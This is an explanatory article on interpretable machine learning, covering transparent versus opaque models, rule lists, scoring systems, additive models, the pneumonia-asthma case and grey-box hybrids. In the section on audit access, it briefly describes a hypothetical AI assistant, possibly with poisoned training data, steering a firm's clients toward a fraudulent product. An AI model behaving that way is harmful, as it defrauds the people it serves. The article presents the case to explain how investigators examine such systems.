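# White-box, grey-box and black-box models: does assessable AI need post-hoc explanation?

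## White-box, grey-box and black-box models, and the claim about assessment

In machine learning, a white-box model is one whose structure a person can read to see how it reaches its output. A black-box model is one whose workings people cannot follow, because it is too complicated or because its owner keeps it secret. A grey-box model combines a readable part with an opaque part. Lenders, courts and hospitals use all three kinds to make or inform decisions about people, and somebody has to check whether a given model is right for the job. Researchers disagree about how far that check depends on being able to read the model. The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin of Duke University has done most to spread the view that only a transparent model can be properly assessed. On this view, an explanation added afterwards is unnecessary for a white-box model and inadequate for a black-box one.

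### Learned models and the three kinds

A model here means a function that turns inputs, called features, into a prediction or a decision. A lender's model might take an applicant's income, current debt and number of late payments, and estimate the chance of default. People wrote such functions by hand long before computers could learn them. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, describes the Burgess system of 1928, which estimated the risk that a prisoner would violate parole and added points for being a "ne'er do well" or a "recent immigrant".

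A learned model takes its content from past cases instead. The designer chooses a family of functions, such as all weighted sums of the features or all short lists of if-then rules. A training procedure then searches that family for the function with the smallest error on cases whose outcomes are known. For a weighted sum, the procedure compares the model's estimates with what past borrowers did, shifts each weight in the direction that reduces the error, and repeats. A designer can train a rule list and a large neural network on the same records, so whether anyone can read the result depends largely on the family.

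Rudin prints one white-box model in full, and it is simple enough to apply by hand. An algorithm called CORELS learned the model from records from Broward County, Florida, to predict whether a person will be arrested within two years. It predicts arrest for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, and for anyone with more than three prior offences. It predicts no arrest for everyone else.

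A deep neural network that detects pneumonia in chest X-rays is a black box. It passes the brightness of each pixel through many layers of arithmetic, and training sets the numbers, or parameters, in every layer. Barredo Arrieta, Díaz-Rodríguez and colleagues (2019), in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, describe deep neural networks as having hundreds of layers and millions of parameters. Anyone who has the model file can print all the parameters, but a radiologist could not tell from the printout which features of the X-ray led to the result.

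A grey-box model combines white-box and black-box models. A bank, for example, might settle clear loan applications with a short list of rules and send the rest to a neural network. The two types can also be combined in training. In *A Grey-Box Ensemble Model Exploiting Black-Box Accuracy and White-Box Intrinsic Interpretability*, Pintelas, Livieris and Pintelas (2020) used a black box to label extra training cases, then trained a white-box model on the enlarged set and used it to make the final predictions. They class decision trees and linear regression as white boxes, and neural networks and random forests (large collections of decision trees that vote) as black boxes. The boundary is not always clear, because a decision tree with thousands of branches is hard for anyone to understand, and researchers distinguish several levels of transparency.

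### Complexity and secrecy

Rudin says a model may be a black box because it is too complicated for any human to understand or because it is proprietary. Her standard example of a proprietary model is COMPAS, a commercial tool that courts across the United States use to estimate whether a defendant will be arrested again. Experts designed COMPAS around survey questions, without any standard machine-learning algorithm. Based on its documentation, Rudin thinks people could understand it quite well if the company released it.

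Publishing a secret model therefore helps much more if the model is simple, because it then becomes a white box. A deep network stays as hard to follow as before, although outsiders learn which variables it uses and what form it has. While a model is secret, they may not even be able to submit test cases. A company that wants to keep its model secret also has a reason to make it more complex than the task requires, because a competitor could work out a very simple model from its outputs.

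A model's complexity, unlike its secrecy, depends on the observer. Sokol and Vogt (2023), in *(Un)reasonable Allure of Ante-hoc Interpretability for High-stakes Domains*, point out that a model is too complicated only if someone finds it so, and they place models on a spectrum of opaqueness. A statistician may easily understand a table of regression coefficients that makes no sense to the loan applicant it concerns.

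### Two other uses of the "box" words

Auditors and security researchers use the same three terms to describe a tester's access to a system. Casper, Kolt and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, use them as software testers do. With black-box access, an auditor can send inputs to a system and study the outputs. Grey-box access adds limited information about the system's internals, such as the activity of some neurons or the probabilities behind an output. White-box access is full access to the system, including its weights and the ability to train it further. Casper, Kolt and colleagues add their own category, "outside-the-box" access, which covers documents, training data and other information about how developers built and deployed the system.

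Even people who work on access use these terms differently. Dehghantanha and Homayoun (2026), in *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access*, imagine a financial firm whose AI assistant, bought from another company, begins to steer clients toward a fraudulent product. The firm has what they call grey-box access, meaning it can search its logs and the instructions it gave the assistant but cannot inspect the underlying model. The company that supplied the model has white-box access and can check whether somebody poisoned the training data. An outside regulator sees only inputs and outputs, so it must draw its conclusions with less confidence. Casper and colleagues use "grey-box" to mean partial access to the model's internals, so they would not apply the term to access to logs.

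Having access to a model is separate from being able to read it. An engineer with every weight of a neural network on disk has white-box access to a black-box model. When a defendant is scored by a simple but secret formula, the model might be perfectly legible, but the defendant has almost no access to it.

In control engineering, the colours describe how much of a model comes from known theory. Ljung describes several shades in *Approaches to Identification of Nonlinear Systems*. Engineers derive a white model from first principles by writing down the physical relations between the quantities involved. An off-white model has some unknown constants in those equations, which engineers estimate from measurements. "Smoke-grey" modelling uses a little physics to transform the data into a more convenient form, and Ljung's rule is that this should take high-school physics and no more than ten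 minutes. A black model is a flexible function that engineers fit to the data without using any physics. *Recovering Governing Equations from Solution Data* (2026) notes that models along this scale differ in how much structure the modeller prescribes in advance.

Engineers still build models this way. Zhou and Köhler (2026), in *Scalable Identification of Physics-Based and Neural Dynamics from Partial Measurements*, modelled a vehicle with known physics and added a neural network for the effects that the equations missed. On real driving data, the combination cut prediction error by about 31 per cent compared with the physics alone. Their model is also grey in the machine-learning sense, because it joins readable equations to an opaque network, but the two senses often don't match. A simulation with thousands of coupled equations is white to an engineer even if nobody can trace how it produced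 a result. A two-variable regression fitted without any theory is easy to read, yet it sits near the black end of the engineer's scale.

From here on, "white-box", "grey-box" and "black-box" refer to whether people can read the model, unless the text speaks expressly of access.

### What an assessor has to find out

To assess a model is to check whether it is right for its use. Barredo Arrieta and colleagues give three reasons for wanting to understand a model: to detect bias, to find small changes in the input that could change a prediction, and to make sure that only meaningful variables determine the output. People affected by a model's decisions mainly want to know the reasons for them. Together, these concerns give five questions to ask when assessing a model.

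- What does the model rely on? Rudin cites a network for reading X-rays that had picked up on the word "portable" printed in the image, which indicates the type of machine and nothing about the patient's lungs.
- Where does it go wrong? During the California wildfires of 2018, Google displayed a company's machine-learning estimate that the air was good for outdoor activities while other models rated it dangerous and residents found ash on their cars.
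- Is it fair? An assessor can compare error rates between groups, but Casper and colleagues warn that a system can pass simple statistical tests for discrimination and still have biases in its underlying reasoning.
- Why did it make this decision? COMPAS takes in more than 130 factors, many of which somebody has to type in. If one entry in a hundred is wrong, and errors fall independently, about 73 per cent of forms will contain at least one. A defendant who wants to contest a score needs to know which entries mattered.
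- What would have changed the decision? A rejected borrower may want to hear that the bank would have approved the loan had the debt been $1,000 lower.

An assessor needs outcome data as well as the model to answer some of these questions. A reader can see at a glance that the three-rule list from Florida uses age, sex and prior offences, but cannot tell from the rules how often they are wrong, or for whom. Other questions seem to require looking inside the model, and much of the disagreement about black boxes is about how many of the five questions an assessor can answer without doing so.

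### The argument for transparent models

A post-hoc explanation uses a separate procedure to account for a finished model's behaviour. *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (2026) describes two main types. One fits a second, simpler model that imitates the original, and the other scores how much each feature mattered. The best-known tools are LIME, which imitates a black box near a single case, and SHAP, which divides a prediction among the features.

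Rudin does not number the steps of the case against relying on such tools, but it comes down to four premises:

1. To assess a model, one must know how it turns inputs into outputs.
2. A transparent model gives people that knowledge.
3. A post-hoc explanation of a black box does not.
4. People can build a transparent model that is accurate enough for the task.

The conclusion is that where assessment matters, people should use a transparent model, and that such a model needs no post-hoc explanation.

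One part of this conclusion can hold even if the other does not. If people can learn all they need to know about a model's workings by reading it, an added explanation is unnecessary, whether or not the model performs well. But the advice to use a transparent model also depends on how well that model performs. If nobody could build an accurate transparent model for reading X-rays, a hospital would have to choose between a weaker model that it could assess and a stronger one that it could not, and the argument offers no basis for that choice.

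Rudin limits the argument to high-stakes decisions and to finding faults in models, and accepts that black boxes are useful during development, for instance to find out how accurate a model can be. Rudin puts forward for discussion a rule that would bar black boxes from certain high-stakes decisions whenever an interpretable model performs equally well. A milder version would only require organisations that introduce black boxes to report how accurate the interpretable alternatives are.

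Later papers make parts of the same argument. *Pushing the Boundaries of Interpretability* (2025) argues that "glassbox" (white-box) models reflect their own logic perfectly and need no additional explanation module. *Beyond Post-hoc Explanation* (2026) criticises post-hoc methods as strongly as Rudin does, describing the explanations they produce as approximations of a system's outputs, with no formal connection to how it reasons.

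Each premise also has critics. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) counters the demand for inside knowledge by arguing for tests that use only inputs and outputs, on the ground that their results are faithful to how the system would behave in practice. Some writers on medicine go further and argue that trials can validate a tool even if its users do not understand how it works. Casper and colleagues think a rigorous audit needs more than outputs, but they propose giving auditors access to the black-box model's internals and better tools for examining them, rather than replacing the model.

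Sokol and Vogt argue that a model can be transparent without its audience understanding it. They also argue against dismissing all post-hoc methods, since a statement such as "with $1,000 less debt the bank would have approved the loan" can be true of a model even when a separate algorithm produced the statement.

The most directly disputed claim is that accurate transparent models are available. Pintelas and colleagues state that most interpretable models are less accurate than black boxes, and Barredo Arrieta and colleagues accept a trade-off between performance and transparency. *Enhancing ML Models Interpretability for Credit Scoring* (2025) cautions that glass-box models may not predict well enough. Rudin calls the necessary trade-off a myth. After working on healthcare, criminal justice, energy and credit, Rudin reported that she had not yet found a high-stakes application that needed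 a complete black box, but allowed that one could exist.

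## What makes a model transparent

The case for transparent models assumes that people who read one will know how it turns inputs into outputs. How far that is true depends on what "transparent" means. A model might be short enough to work through by hand, long but made of parts that each have a clear meaning, or trained by a method that mathematicians understand well. Many models have only one of these properties.

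### Lipton's three levels

In *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, Lipton (2016) considers the transparency of the whole model, its individual parts and the algorithm that trained it.

Transparency of the whole model is called simulatability. A model is simulatable if a person can calculate its prediction step by step from the input and the model's parameters in a reasonable time. Lipton accepts that "reasonable" is subjective, but thinks human limits keep disagreement about it within a few orders of magnitude. By this definition, a model's size matters more than its type. Linear models with enough features, long rule lists and deep decision trees are not simulatable, and a compact neural network may be more transparent than any of them.

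A model is decomposable if each input, parameter and calculation has an intuitive explanation. For example, a node in a decision tree might represent all patients whose blood pressure is above a certain value, and a weight in a linear model might represent the strength of the association between a feature and the outcome. A model built on anonymous or heavily engineered features is not decomposable, even if its arithmetic is simple.

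Algorithmic transparency concerns the training procedure. For a linear model, mathematicians can prove that training will settle on a single best solution, even on a new dataset. Lipton wrote that deep learning offered no such guarantee, because people did not understand why its training methods worked well. Such a guarantee does not establish whether anyone can read the resulting model.

Lipton also points out that humans have none of these forms of transparency. A judge can give reasons for a sentence but cannot list the steps their brain took to reach it.

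### Rudin's definition

Rudin doubts that one definition of interpretability can serve every field, but says an interpretable model is usually "constrained in model form" so that it is useful to someone or respects what people know about the domain. The constraint might be sparsity (having very few terms), a law of physics, or monotonicity (the prediction may only rise, or only fall, as a given feature increases). For tables of meaningful features, Rudin often recommends sparsity because people can hold only about seven things in mind at once, and a short model lets them see how the variables work together.

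*Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment* (2026) applies a monotonicity constraint to a prison scoring system by restricting its weights to non-negative whole numbers. Predicted risk therefore rises with adverse indicators and falls as a prisoner responds to rehabilitation. This matches what prison staff expect, and no line on the score sheet lowers the predicted risk for a worse record.

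Rudin describes a spectrum from fully transparent models to lightly constrained ones, some of which fall outside Lipton's levels. For example, a bank could constrain a large neural network so that its estimate of risk never falls when an applicant's debt rises. An assessor could rely on that property without being able to follow anything else the network does. Rudin also requires a model to respect expert knowledge of its field, which Lipton does not, so a model that people can follow may still fail Rudin's standard if it breaks a rule that every expert takes for granted.

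### Rule lists

A rule list is a series of if-then statements that a person applies in order, stopping at the first one that fits. Angelino, Larus-Stone and colleagues (2017), in *Learning Certifiably Optimal Rule Lists for Categorical Data*, introduced CORELS, the algorithm behind the Florida list for predicting arrest within two years. In full, the list is:

```
IF       age 18–20 and male                  → arrest
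ELSE IF  age 21–23 and 2–3 prior offences    → arrest
ELSE IF  more than 3 prior offences          → arrest
ELSE                                         → no arrest
```

The model predicts no arrest for a woman of 19 with two prior offences, because she matches none of the three rules. It predicts arrest for a woman of 22 with the same record, but would predict no arrest if she had one prior offence fewer. It also predicts arrest for a man of 19 with a clean record, based only on his age and sex, and nothing he does will change that prediction until he turns 21. A defence lawyer could find all of this in a few minutes, and could then argue about whether a court should consider a defendant's sex at all.

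CORELS chooses the list with the lowest value of

R = (share of training cases the list gets wrong) + λ × (number of rules)

The constant λ (lambda) is the penalty for each rule. If it is 0.01, an extra rule counts against the model as much as misclassifying 1 per cent of the training cases. With 7,000 cases, a fourth rule would have to correct at least 70 mistakes to be worth adding.

Finding the best list is hard because there are so many possible lists. Rudin says that checking them all on a laptop might take until the end of the universe, even for a fairly small dataset. CORELS avoids this by building lists from the top. If the opening rules misclassify a case, no later rule can correct it, so those errors plus λ for each rule so far set a minimum R for every list that opens the same way. Suppose the best complete list so far has an R of 0.35. If two opening rules misclassify 34 per cent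 of the cases and λ is 0.01, every list that begins with them has an R of at least 0.36, so CORELS discards them all without checking each one. The penalty λ also limits the length of the best list. A list with no rules, which always predicts the more common outcome, is wrong at most half the time, so with λ at 0.01 the best list cannot have more than 50 rules.

CORELS stops when it has examined or eliminated every list. It returns the best one, with a certificate that no other list made from the same candidate rules has a lower R on the training data. In the tests by Angelino and colleagues, CORELS generally found the best list within seconds and certified it within about ten minutes. Older methods add conditions one at a time and then prune the unhelpful ones, taking whatever looks best at each step without searching for the best model overall. Rudin says they might use 200 conditions where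 five would be as accurate. When such a model performs badly, its builders cannot tell whether rule lists are too simple for the problem or the search missed a good one, whereas a certificate rules out the second explanation.

Angelino and colleagues report that their lists are about as accurate as COMPAS on the Florida data, but they warn against using them to make policy. The lists do not describe causes, and they do not account for how much worse one kind of mistake may be than the other.

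### Scoring systems

A scoring system adds up small whole numbers of points and converts the total into a risk. Physicians have developed hundreds of them, mostly by hand. Rudin prints one that an algorithm called RiskSLIM learned from data, for the risk that a person will be arrested within three years of release:

| Condition | Points |
|---|---|
| At least two prior arrests | +1 |
| Prior arrests reach a second, higher cut-off | +1 |
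| Prior arrests for local ordinance offences | +1 |
| Aged 18 to 24 at release | +1 |
| Aged 40 or over at release | −1 |

| Score | −1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk | 11.9% | 26.9% | 50.0% | 73.1% | 88.1% | 95.3% |

A person released at 22 with three prior arrests, none of them for a local ordinance offence, gets one point for having at least two arrests and one for age. The total of 2 points means a risk of 73.1 per cent.

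The percentages come from the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. Here the risk is 1 / (1 + e^−(score − 1)), so a score of 2 gives 1 / (1 + e^−1), or 0.731. Each point multiplies the odds of arrest by about 2.7. Readers can also see from the table how coarse the model is. If the same person left prison at 25 instead of 22, the risk would be 50 per cent, and the entire drop would happen on the 25th birthday.

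RiskSLIM finds the points by solving an optimisation problem much like the one for rule lists. It tries to minimise

(1/n) Σᵢ log(1 + exp(−yᵢ Σⱼ bⱼxᵢⱼ)) + λ × (number of non-zero bⱼ)

n is the number of training cases, xᵢⱼ is the value of feature j for person i, and yᵢ is 1 if that person was arrested again and −1 if not. The points bⱼ must be whole numbers from −10 to 10. The logarithm penalises the model for giving a low probability to what actually happened, and λ is again the penalty for each term.

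Fitting an ordinary regression and rounding off the weights would be easier, but *Learning Optimized Risk Scores* (2016) warns that rounding can spoil a model's calibration (the match between the risks it predicts and how often the event occurs) in ways that are hard to repair. One physician who worked with Rudin had spent months adding, dropping and rounding variables by hand before turning to RiskSLIM.

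A slightly different set of records might also have produced a different table. *In Pursuit of Interpretable, Fair and Accurate Machine Learning* (2020) reports five runs of RiskSLIM on overlapping portions of a large dataset from Kentucky. For drug offences and for violent offences over two years, all five runs produced identical tables. This is good evidence of stability for those problems, though the portions shared much of their data.

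### Additive models

A scoring system gives everyone past a cut-off the same points. A generalized additive model (GAM), which statisticians introduced in the 1980s, replaces the points with a curve for each feature:

g(E[y]) = β₀ + Σⱼ fⱼ(xⱼ)

E[y] is the expected outcome, such as a patient's probability of dying, and β₀ is a baseline. Each fⱼ is a curve that gives the contribution of one feature at each of its values. The link function g puts the expected outcome on a scale where contributions can be added. For a yes-or-no outcome, that scale is usually the logarithm of the odds. Ordinary logistic regression is the special case where every curve is a straight line.

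Separate curves cannot express the fact that, say, cancer raises the risk more for a young patient than for an old one. A second version of the model adds terms for pairs of features:

g(E[y]) = β₀ + Σⱼ fⱼ(xⱼ) + Σᵢⱼ fᵢⱼ(xᵢ, xⱼ)

People can read a pair term as a heat map, with one feature along each axis and colour showing the contribution. Terms for three or more features are possible, but *Pushing the Boundaries of Interpretability* notes that the usual software leaves them out of its overall picture of the model.

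The best-known modern version is the explainable boosting machine, which Nori, Jenkins and colleagues (2019) released as free software in *InterpretML*. According to *Enhancing ML Models Interpretability for Credit Scoring*, the algorithm fits a small decision tree to the model's current errors using only one feature, adds a little of the result to that feature's curve, and recalculates the errors. It then does the same with each of the other features in turn and starts again after the last one. For the best results, Nori and colleagues recommend 5,000 passes, with each tree counting for only a hundredth of its full effect, so that the order of the features does not matter. The algorithm also repeats the training on many random samples of the data and averages the results.

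The model stays readable even though thousands of small trees would normally make a black box. Each tree uses only one feature, or two in a pair term, so all the trees for a feature add up to a single curve. This limit on the features in each tree is what Rudin means by a constraint on form. To make a prediction, the software looks up the patient's value on each curve, adds the contributions and converts the total into a probability.

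The constraint makes the curves readable but doesn't guarantee that they make sense. *Value-oriented policy distillation for interpretable wind farm power control* (2026) describes explainable boosting machines as accurate and transparent, but cautions that an expert may be unable to justify what the curves show.

### The pneumonia case

*Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes a mid-1990s research project in the United States that tried to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the others at home. The most accurate model was a neural network. Another team member used a method that learned readable rules from the same kind of data, and one of those rules was that a history of asthma lowers a patient's risk of dying from pneumonia.

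The doctors on the project thought the pattern was real. Hospitals usually sent pneumonia patients with asthma straight to intensive care, and Caruana (2017) adds in *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care* that these patients probably notice breathing trouble early and seek help sooner. The treatment worked so well that they died at a lower rate than the general population. A hospital that used the prediction to send asthmatics home would have taken away the care that lowered their risk of death.

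The researchers decided against using the neural network on patients and chose logistic regression, although it was less accurate. They knew several ways to correct the network's error about asthma, but they worried about what else it had learned. It might, for example, have rated pregnant women as low risk because they, like asthma patients, received aggressive treatment. The logistic regression had also learned to rate asthma patients as low risk, but the researchers could correct that by changing one weight.

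About twenty years later, Caruana and colleagues trained an additive model on one of the project's datasets, with 14,199 patients and 46 features. The model had 56 terms, one for each feature and ten for pairs of features, out of 1,035 possible pairs. The asthma graph again showed lower risk. The graphs for chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain also showed lower risk, which nobody on the original project had noticed. Caruana and colleagues suspected the same cause, that these patients may get care earlier and more aggressively.

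Other graphs raised questions about the data. The one for heart rate showed high risk at very low and very high rates and no variation in between. The researchers found that no patient had a recorded rate between 40 and 120. The database held a zero for 91 per cent of patients, apparently because staff entered zero whenever the rate was normal or nobody had measured it. The age curve had small jumps at 67 and 86 and a drop after 100. The jump at 67 might reflect retirement and a change of health insurance, while the drop probably came from having very few patients of that age. In slides for a later talk, Caruana (2022) corrected the drop by forcing the curve never to fall as age rises.

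The model is easy to edit because its terms are separate. An expert can delete the asthma graph or redraw it so that asthma raises the risk. Every graph averages zero across the training patients, so deleting one does not raise or lower the predictions overall. Caruana warns, however, that removing asthma from the data and retraining does not solve the problem. Other features correlated with asthma can take over part of its effect, where it is harder to see.

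Whether the asthma graph needs correcting depends on what it is used for. An insurer forecasting deaths under current care should leave it unchanged, since asthmatics who get that care die less often, but a hospital deciding whom to admit must change it.

The case is strong evidence that a readable model helps people notice faults, but weaker evidence about how to fix them. The graph showed that the model gave asthmatics a lower risk. Doctors had to explain why, and nobody could determine the right value from the data because so few asthmatics had gone without intensive treatment. The team also did not establish that the neural network had learned the same patterns, although Caruana believes it had. Someone who already suspected a problem with asthma could have tested the network by changing that one entry and watching the output, whereas the graphs made the problem visible even to someone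 who did not suspect it.

### Hard cases

A decision tree with 500 leaves may need only nine yes-or-no questions to classify a case, since nine answers can separate 512 groups. A bank clerk could follow one applicant through it in a minute, but the whole tree contains 499 questions, too many for anyone to keep in mind. Lipton suggests that simulatability might come in two kinds, one based on the size of the model and the other on the work needed for a single prediction. The tree is transparent to an applicant who wants to know why they were refused, but a regulator who wants to know how it treats young people in general would need a computer to search it.

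Rudin defends large models of this sort for some uses. A lender might refuse anyone who meets at least one of several hundred conditions, such as having four or more bad past trades. The lender then has to show a rejected client only the condition that applied. Rudin assumes that nobody needs a justification for being granted a loan. A full explanation of an approval would have to list every condition in the model, because the applicant must have met none of them.

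Linear and additive models get harder to read when they have thousands of correlated features. Caruana and colleagues built an additive model with 3,956 features to predict which patients would return to hospital within 30 days. It had more than 4,000 terms, and they showed only the six largest contributions for each of three patients. For one patient, whose predicted risk was 93 per cent, the top four contributions were for inpatient visits ever, in the past year, in the past six months and in the past three. Each raised the log-odds by between 0.21 and 0.31, but together they added 1.11, enough to triple the odds. A reader who took the terms one at a time would underestimate how much the patient's hospital history mattered.

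Correlation also makes individual weights unreliable as statements about the world. If two features are always equal, weights of 1 and 1 give the same predictions as 2 and 0, or 5 and −3. Someone who saw only the last pair might conclude that the second feature lowers the risk. In Lipton's example, flu vaccination may seem to raise or lower the risk of flu depending on whether the model also includes old age, infancy and weak immunity. Rudin accepts that correlated features can produce very different models with equal accuracy, but sees this as an advantage because experts can pick the model that makes most sense to them. That helps whoever builds the model, but an assessor who receives only the finished version can trust its weights as a record of the calculation, not as findings about patients.

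The six-term summaries also complicate the claim that white-box models need no added explanation. Each term's contribution is exact, not estimated by a separate model. But somebody had to write a procedure to sort the terms and decide how many to show, and Caruana and colleagues admit that six terms cannot fully describe a patient's case.

Making the model itself shorter avoids this problem. In *How Simple Can It Get?*, Lumadjeng, Birbil and Acar (2026) began with an equation for loan default that multiplied together powers of 42 features, which was fully open to inspection but very hard to read. Cutting it to about seven features hardly affected how well it picked out defaulters, but the short equation did not rank borrowers in quite the same order as the long one. People who read the short equation are therefore reading the actual model only if the lender uses it to make decisions. If the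 lender keeps using the long equation and prints the short one in its letters, the letters contain only an approximation.

The same paper includes a short formula that nobody can interpret. Its card-fraud data consist of anonymised components, each a mixture of original measurements that the data do not identify. Lumadjeng and colleagues pruned their equation to three features. Anyone with a calculator could reproduce its predictions, so it is simulatable. But it is not decomposable, because an assessor could not tell whether one of the three features stood for the size of a purchase or the age of the cardholder.

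Publishing a neural network's weights makes it readable only if the network is very small. A student could work through a network with two inputs and three hidden units, which has 13 parameters. A network with ten million weights needs at least ten million multiplications if it uses each weight once, and a person doing one per second would need almost four months. The person would still not know why the network produced its output, because the intermediate numbers do not stand for anything that people have a name for.

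Lipton notes that neural networks often work directly on words or pixels, which everyone recognises, while a linear model may need heavily engineered features to perform as well. A network's inputs can therefore be more meaningful than a linear model's, even though its parameters are less so. This is a real objection to treating linear models as transparent by default, but it does not make the published network readable.

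### What each level tells an assessor

Simulatability and decomposability help with different parts of an assessment, and some things remain unknown even when a model has both.

| Question | What working through the model gives | What meaningful parts add | What is still missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| What does it rely on? | Every input and how it enters the result | Whether an expert would accept that input | Whether the input causes the outcome |
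| Where does it go wrong? | Odd jumps and gaps between similar cases | Terms that contradict expert knowledge, such as asthma | How often it is wrong, which takes outcome data |
| Is it fair? | Whether the formula treats two given people differently | Whether it uses race or sex, or a likely stand-in for them | Error rates for each group |
| Why did it make this decision? | The full calculation | Reasons that the person can dispute | Whether the entries on the form were correct |
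| What would have changed the decision? | Which changes flip the result | Whether the person could make them | Whether making them would alter the real risk |

Algorithmic transparency concerns the process that produced the model. It lets an assessor learn whether training again on the same data would give the same result, or whether the builders overlooked a better model of the same type. This doesn't directly answer any of the five questions, but it is useful when a company retrains its model every month and nobody has time to read each version. However, even a procedure with a perfect guarantee will reproduce any flaws in its data.

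Reading a model reveals bad data only if the fault leaves a visible mark, as it did on the heart-rate graph. Barenstein (2019), in *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited*, describes a fault that leaves no such mark. The news organisation ProPublica collected records of Broward County defendants that many researchers have used to study fairness. Measuring rearrest within two years requires following every defendant for two years. ProPublica's two-year file correctly left out people who had entered the records too late for this and had not been rearrested, but it kept 998 late entrants who had been. This raised the file's two-year rearrest rate to 45.1 per cent, compared with the 36.2 per cent Barenstein found after removing the late entrants.

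An additive model trained on the uncorrected file would overstate the risk by about nine percentage points on average, because training sets its baseline to match the rate in the data. Its curves could all look reasonable to a criminologist, and testing it on other cases from the same file would not expose the error, since those cases have the same inflated rate. Barenstein found the problem by plotting the dates on which defendants had entered the records, without looking inside any model.

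## Grey-box models

Rudin presents a choice between a readable model and an opaque one. Designers have also combined the two, hoping to keep most of a black box's accuracy along with something an assessor can read. How much stays opaque depends on whether the black box only helps prepare the training data, decides some of the cases, or does part of the calculation for every case.

### Opaque teachers and readable students

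Labels are often the most expensive part of a dataset. A hospital may hold thousands of patient records but have confirmed diagnoses for only a few hundred, too few to train a good decision tree. Grau, Sengupta and colleagues (2016), in *Grey-Box Model*, proposed using a black box to fill in the missing labels:

1. Train a black box, such as a random forest, on the labelled cases.
2. Use it to label the remaining cases.
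3. Train a white box, such as a decision tree, on all the cases.
4. Use the white box alone to make predictions.

The black box acts as the white box's teacher. Grau and colleagues tested the method on 121 public datasets, hiding some of the labels to imitate a shortage. When 5 to 70 per cent of the training cases kept their labels, a decision tree taught by a random forest did considerably better than a tree trained only on the labelled cases. The advantage shrank as the labelled share approached 100 per cent, because the random forest could add less. The random forest remained more accurate than the tree it taught.

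A fuller set of tests followed in *An Interpretable Semi-Supervised Classifier Using Two Different Strategies for Amended Self-Labeling* (Grau, Sengupta and colleagues, 2020), on 55 datasets of between 100 and 19,000 cases. It reports Cohen's kappa, which corrects accuracy for lucky guesses:

kappa = (accuracy − accuracy expected by chance) / (1 − accuracy expected by chance)

If 90 per cent of patients are healthy, a model that calls everyone healthy is 90 per cent accurate but has a kappa of 0. With a random forest as teacher and a rule list as student, the average kappa was 0.56 when 10 per cent of the training cases had labels and 0.62 when 40 per cent did. With a neural network as teacher, the rule list averaged 0.50 and 0.57. Changing the type of student made little difference, so the readable student's accuracy depended mainly on its opaque teacher. Four older self-labelling methods,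 whose final models people could not easily read, averaged between 0.48 and 0.51 when 10 per cent of the cases had labels.

But with 10 per cent of the labels, the students had on average three to four times as many rules as white boxes trained on the labelled cases alone. Grau and colleagues reduced this to roughly twice as many by giving less weight to cases whose labels differed from those of similar cases.

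Pintelas and colleagues used a teacher that adds only its most confident predictions to the training set, retrains on the result and repeats. They tested this on six datasets, two each from education, finance and medicine. When people had labelled no more than 30 per cent of the data, the student usually did better than a white box that had labelled its own extra cases. With 40 or 50 per cent, the two were about equal. The student did nearly as well as a black box on most of the datasets, but clearly worse on both sets of school records.

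One of the medical datasets describes 116 people, 64 of whom had breast cancer. The student model for this dataset is a small decision tree. Pintelas and colleagues give the example of a 51-year-old for whom the tree predicts cancer because the person is over 37, has an insulin-resistance index below 2.36 and has a glucose level above 91.5. A doctor could check this reasoning in seconds. In the hardest test, however, only about a dozen of the 116 people would have had confirmed diagnoses. Pintelas and colleagues warn that a teacher model trained on so few cases may mislabel many others, and that the student would then be trained on those errors.

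The student needs no post-hoc explanation, because people can read the same tree that makes the predictions. But they can't see from the tree where its training labels came from. Suppose a hospital has 1,000 records, doctors have labelled 100, and the teacher labels the other 900 with 85 per cent accuracy. The training set then contains 135 wrong labels, which is more than the 100 the doctors provided. If most of the errors concern older patients, the student may learn a rule about age from them that looks as plausible as its other rules.

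An assessor can catch errors the student inherited from the teacher by testing the student on new patients with confirmed diagnoses. Explaining the teacher might help find the cause of these errors, but the assessor can measure their effect without that explanation. Both research groups did this early work on small tables of data, and neither studied whether people reading a student could spot inherited errors.

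### Rules for some cases and a black box for the rest

In another design the black box stays in use, but only for cases that a set of rules does not handle. In symbols:

```
f(x) = r(x)    if at least one rule applies to case x
f(x) = b(x)    otherwise
```

Here r stands for the rules and b for the black box. Coverage is the share of cases the rules handle. Papers on these hybrids usually call it the model's "transparency", although 60 per cent coverage means that 60 per cent of people get a fully readable decision and the rest get an opaque one.

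Wang and Lin (2021), in *Hybrid Predictive Models*, start with a finished black box and learn two sets of rules to go in front of it. Anyone who meets a positive rule gets a positive prediction. Anyone else who meets a negative rule gets a negative one, and the black box handles whoever is left. Training looks for the rules with the lowest value of

error of the whole hybrid + α₁ × (number of conditions in the rules) − α₂ × coverage

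A larger α₁ makes the rules shorter, and a larger α₂ makes them cover more people. The search starts with no rules and adds or removes one at a time, occasionally accepting a worse set so that it doesn't get stuck. It uses only the black box's outputs, so a buyer could build such rules for a product whose maker keeps the model secret.

Wang and Lin give an example that predicts from US census records whether someone earns more than $50,000 a year. The hybrid has two rules, and both predict a lower income:

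- The person has no capital gains or losses, no more than 13 years of education and no bachelor's degree, and does not work in technical support.
- The person is 41 or younger, has no capital gains, works less than 40 hours a week and is not married to a civilian.

These two rules cover 71.6 per cent of people. The hybrid is 85.0 per cent accurate, only slightly less than the black box alone at 85.6 per cent. But every prediction of a high income comes from the black box. A lender using this model could give many rejected applicants an exact reason, but could not explain any acceptance. The missing explanations do little harm if, as Rudin assumes, nobody needs a justification for being granted a loan, but they would matter to an auditor who wanted to know which applicants the model favours.

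The effect of coverage on accuracy varied between datasets. In survey data about young people's exposure to violence, sending 80 per cent of cases to the readable part slightly improved accuracy. In records of police stops in New York, accuracy fell steadily as coverage rose. Wang and Lin also found that a hybrid can be a poor compromise. In a study of heart disease, a linear model with 19 terms predicted better than some of the hybrids and was readable for every patient.

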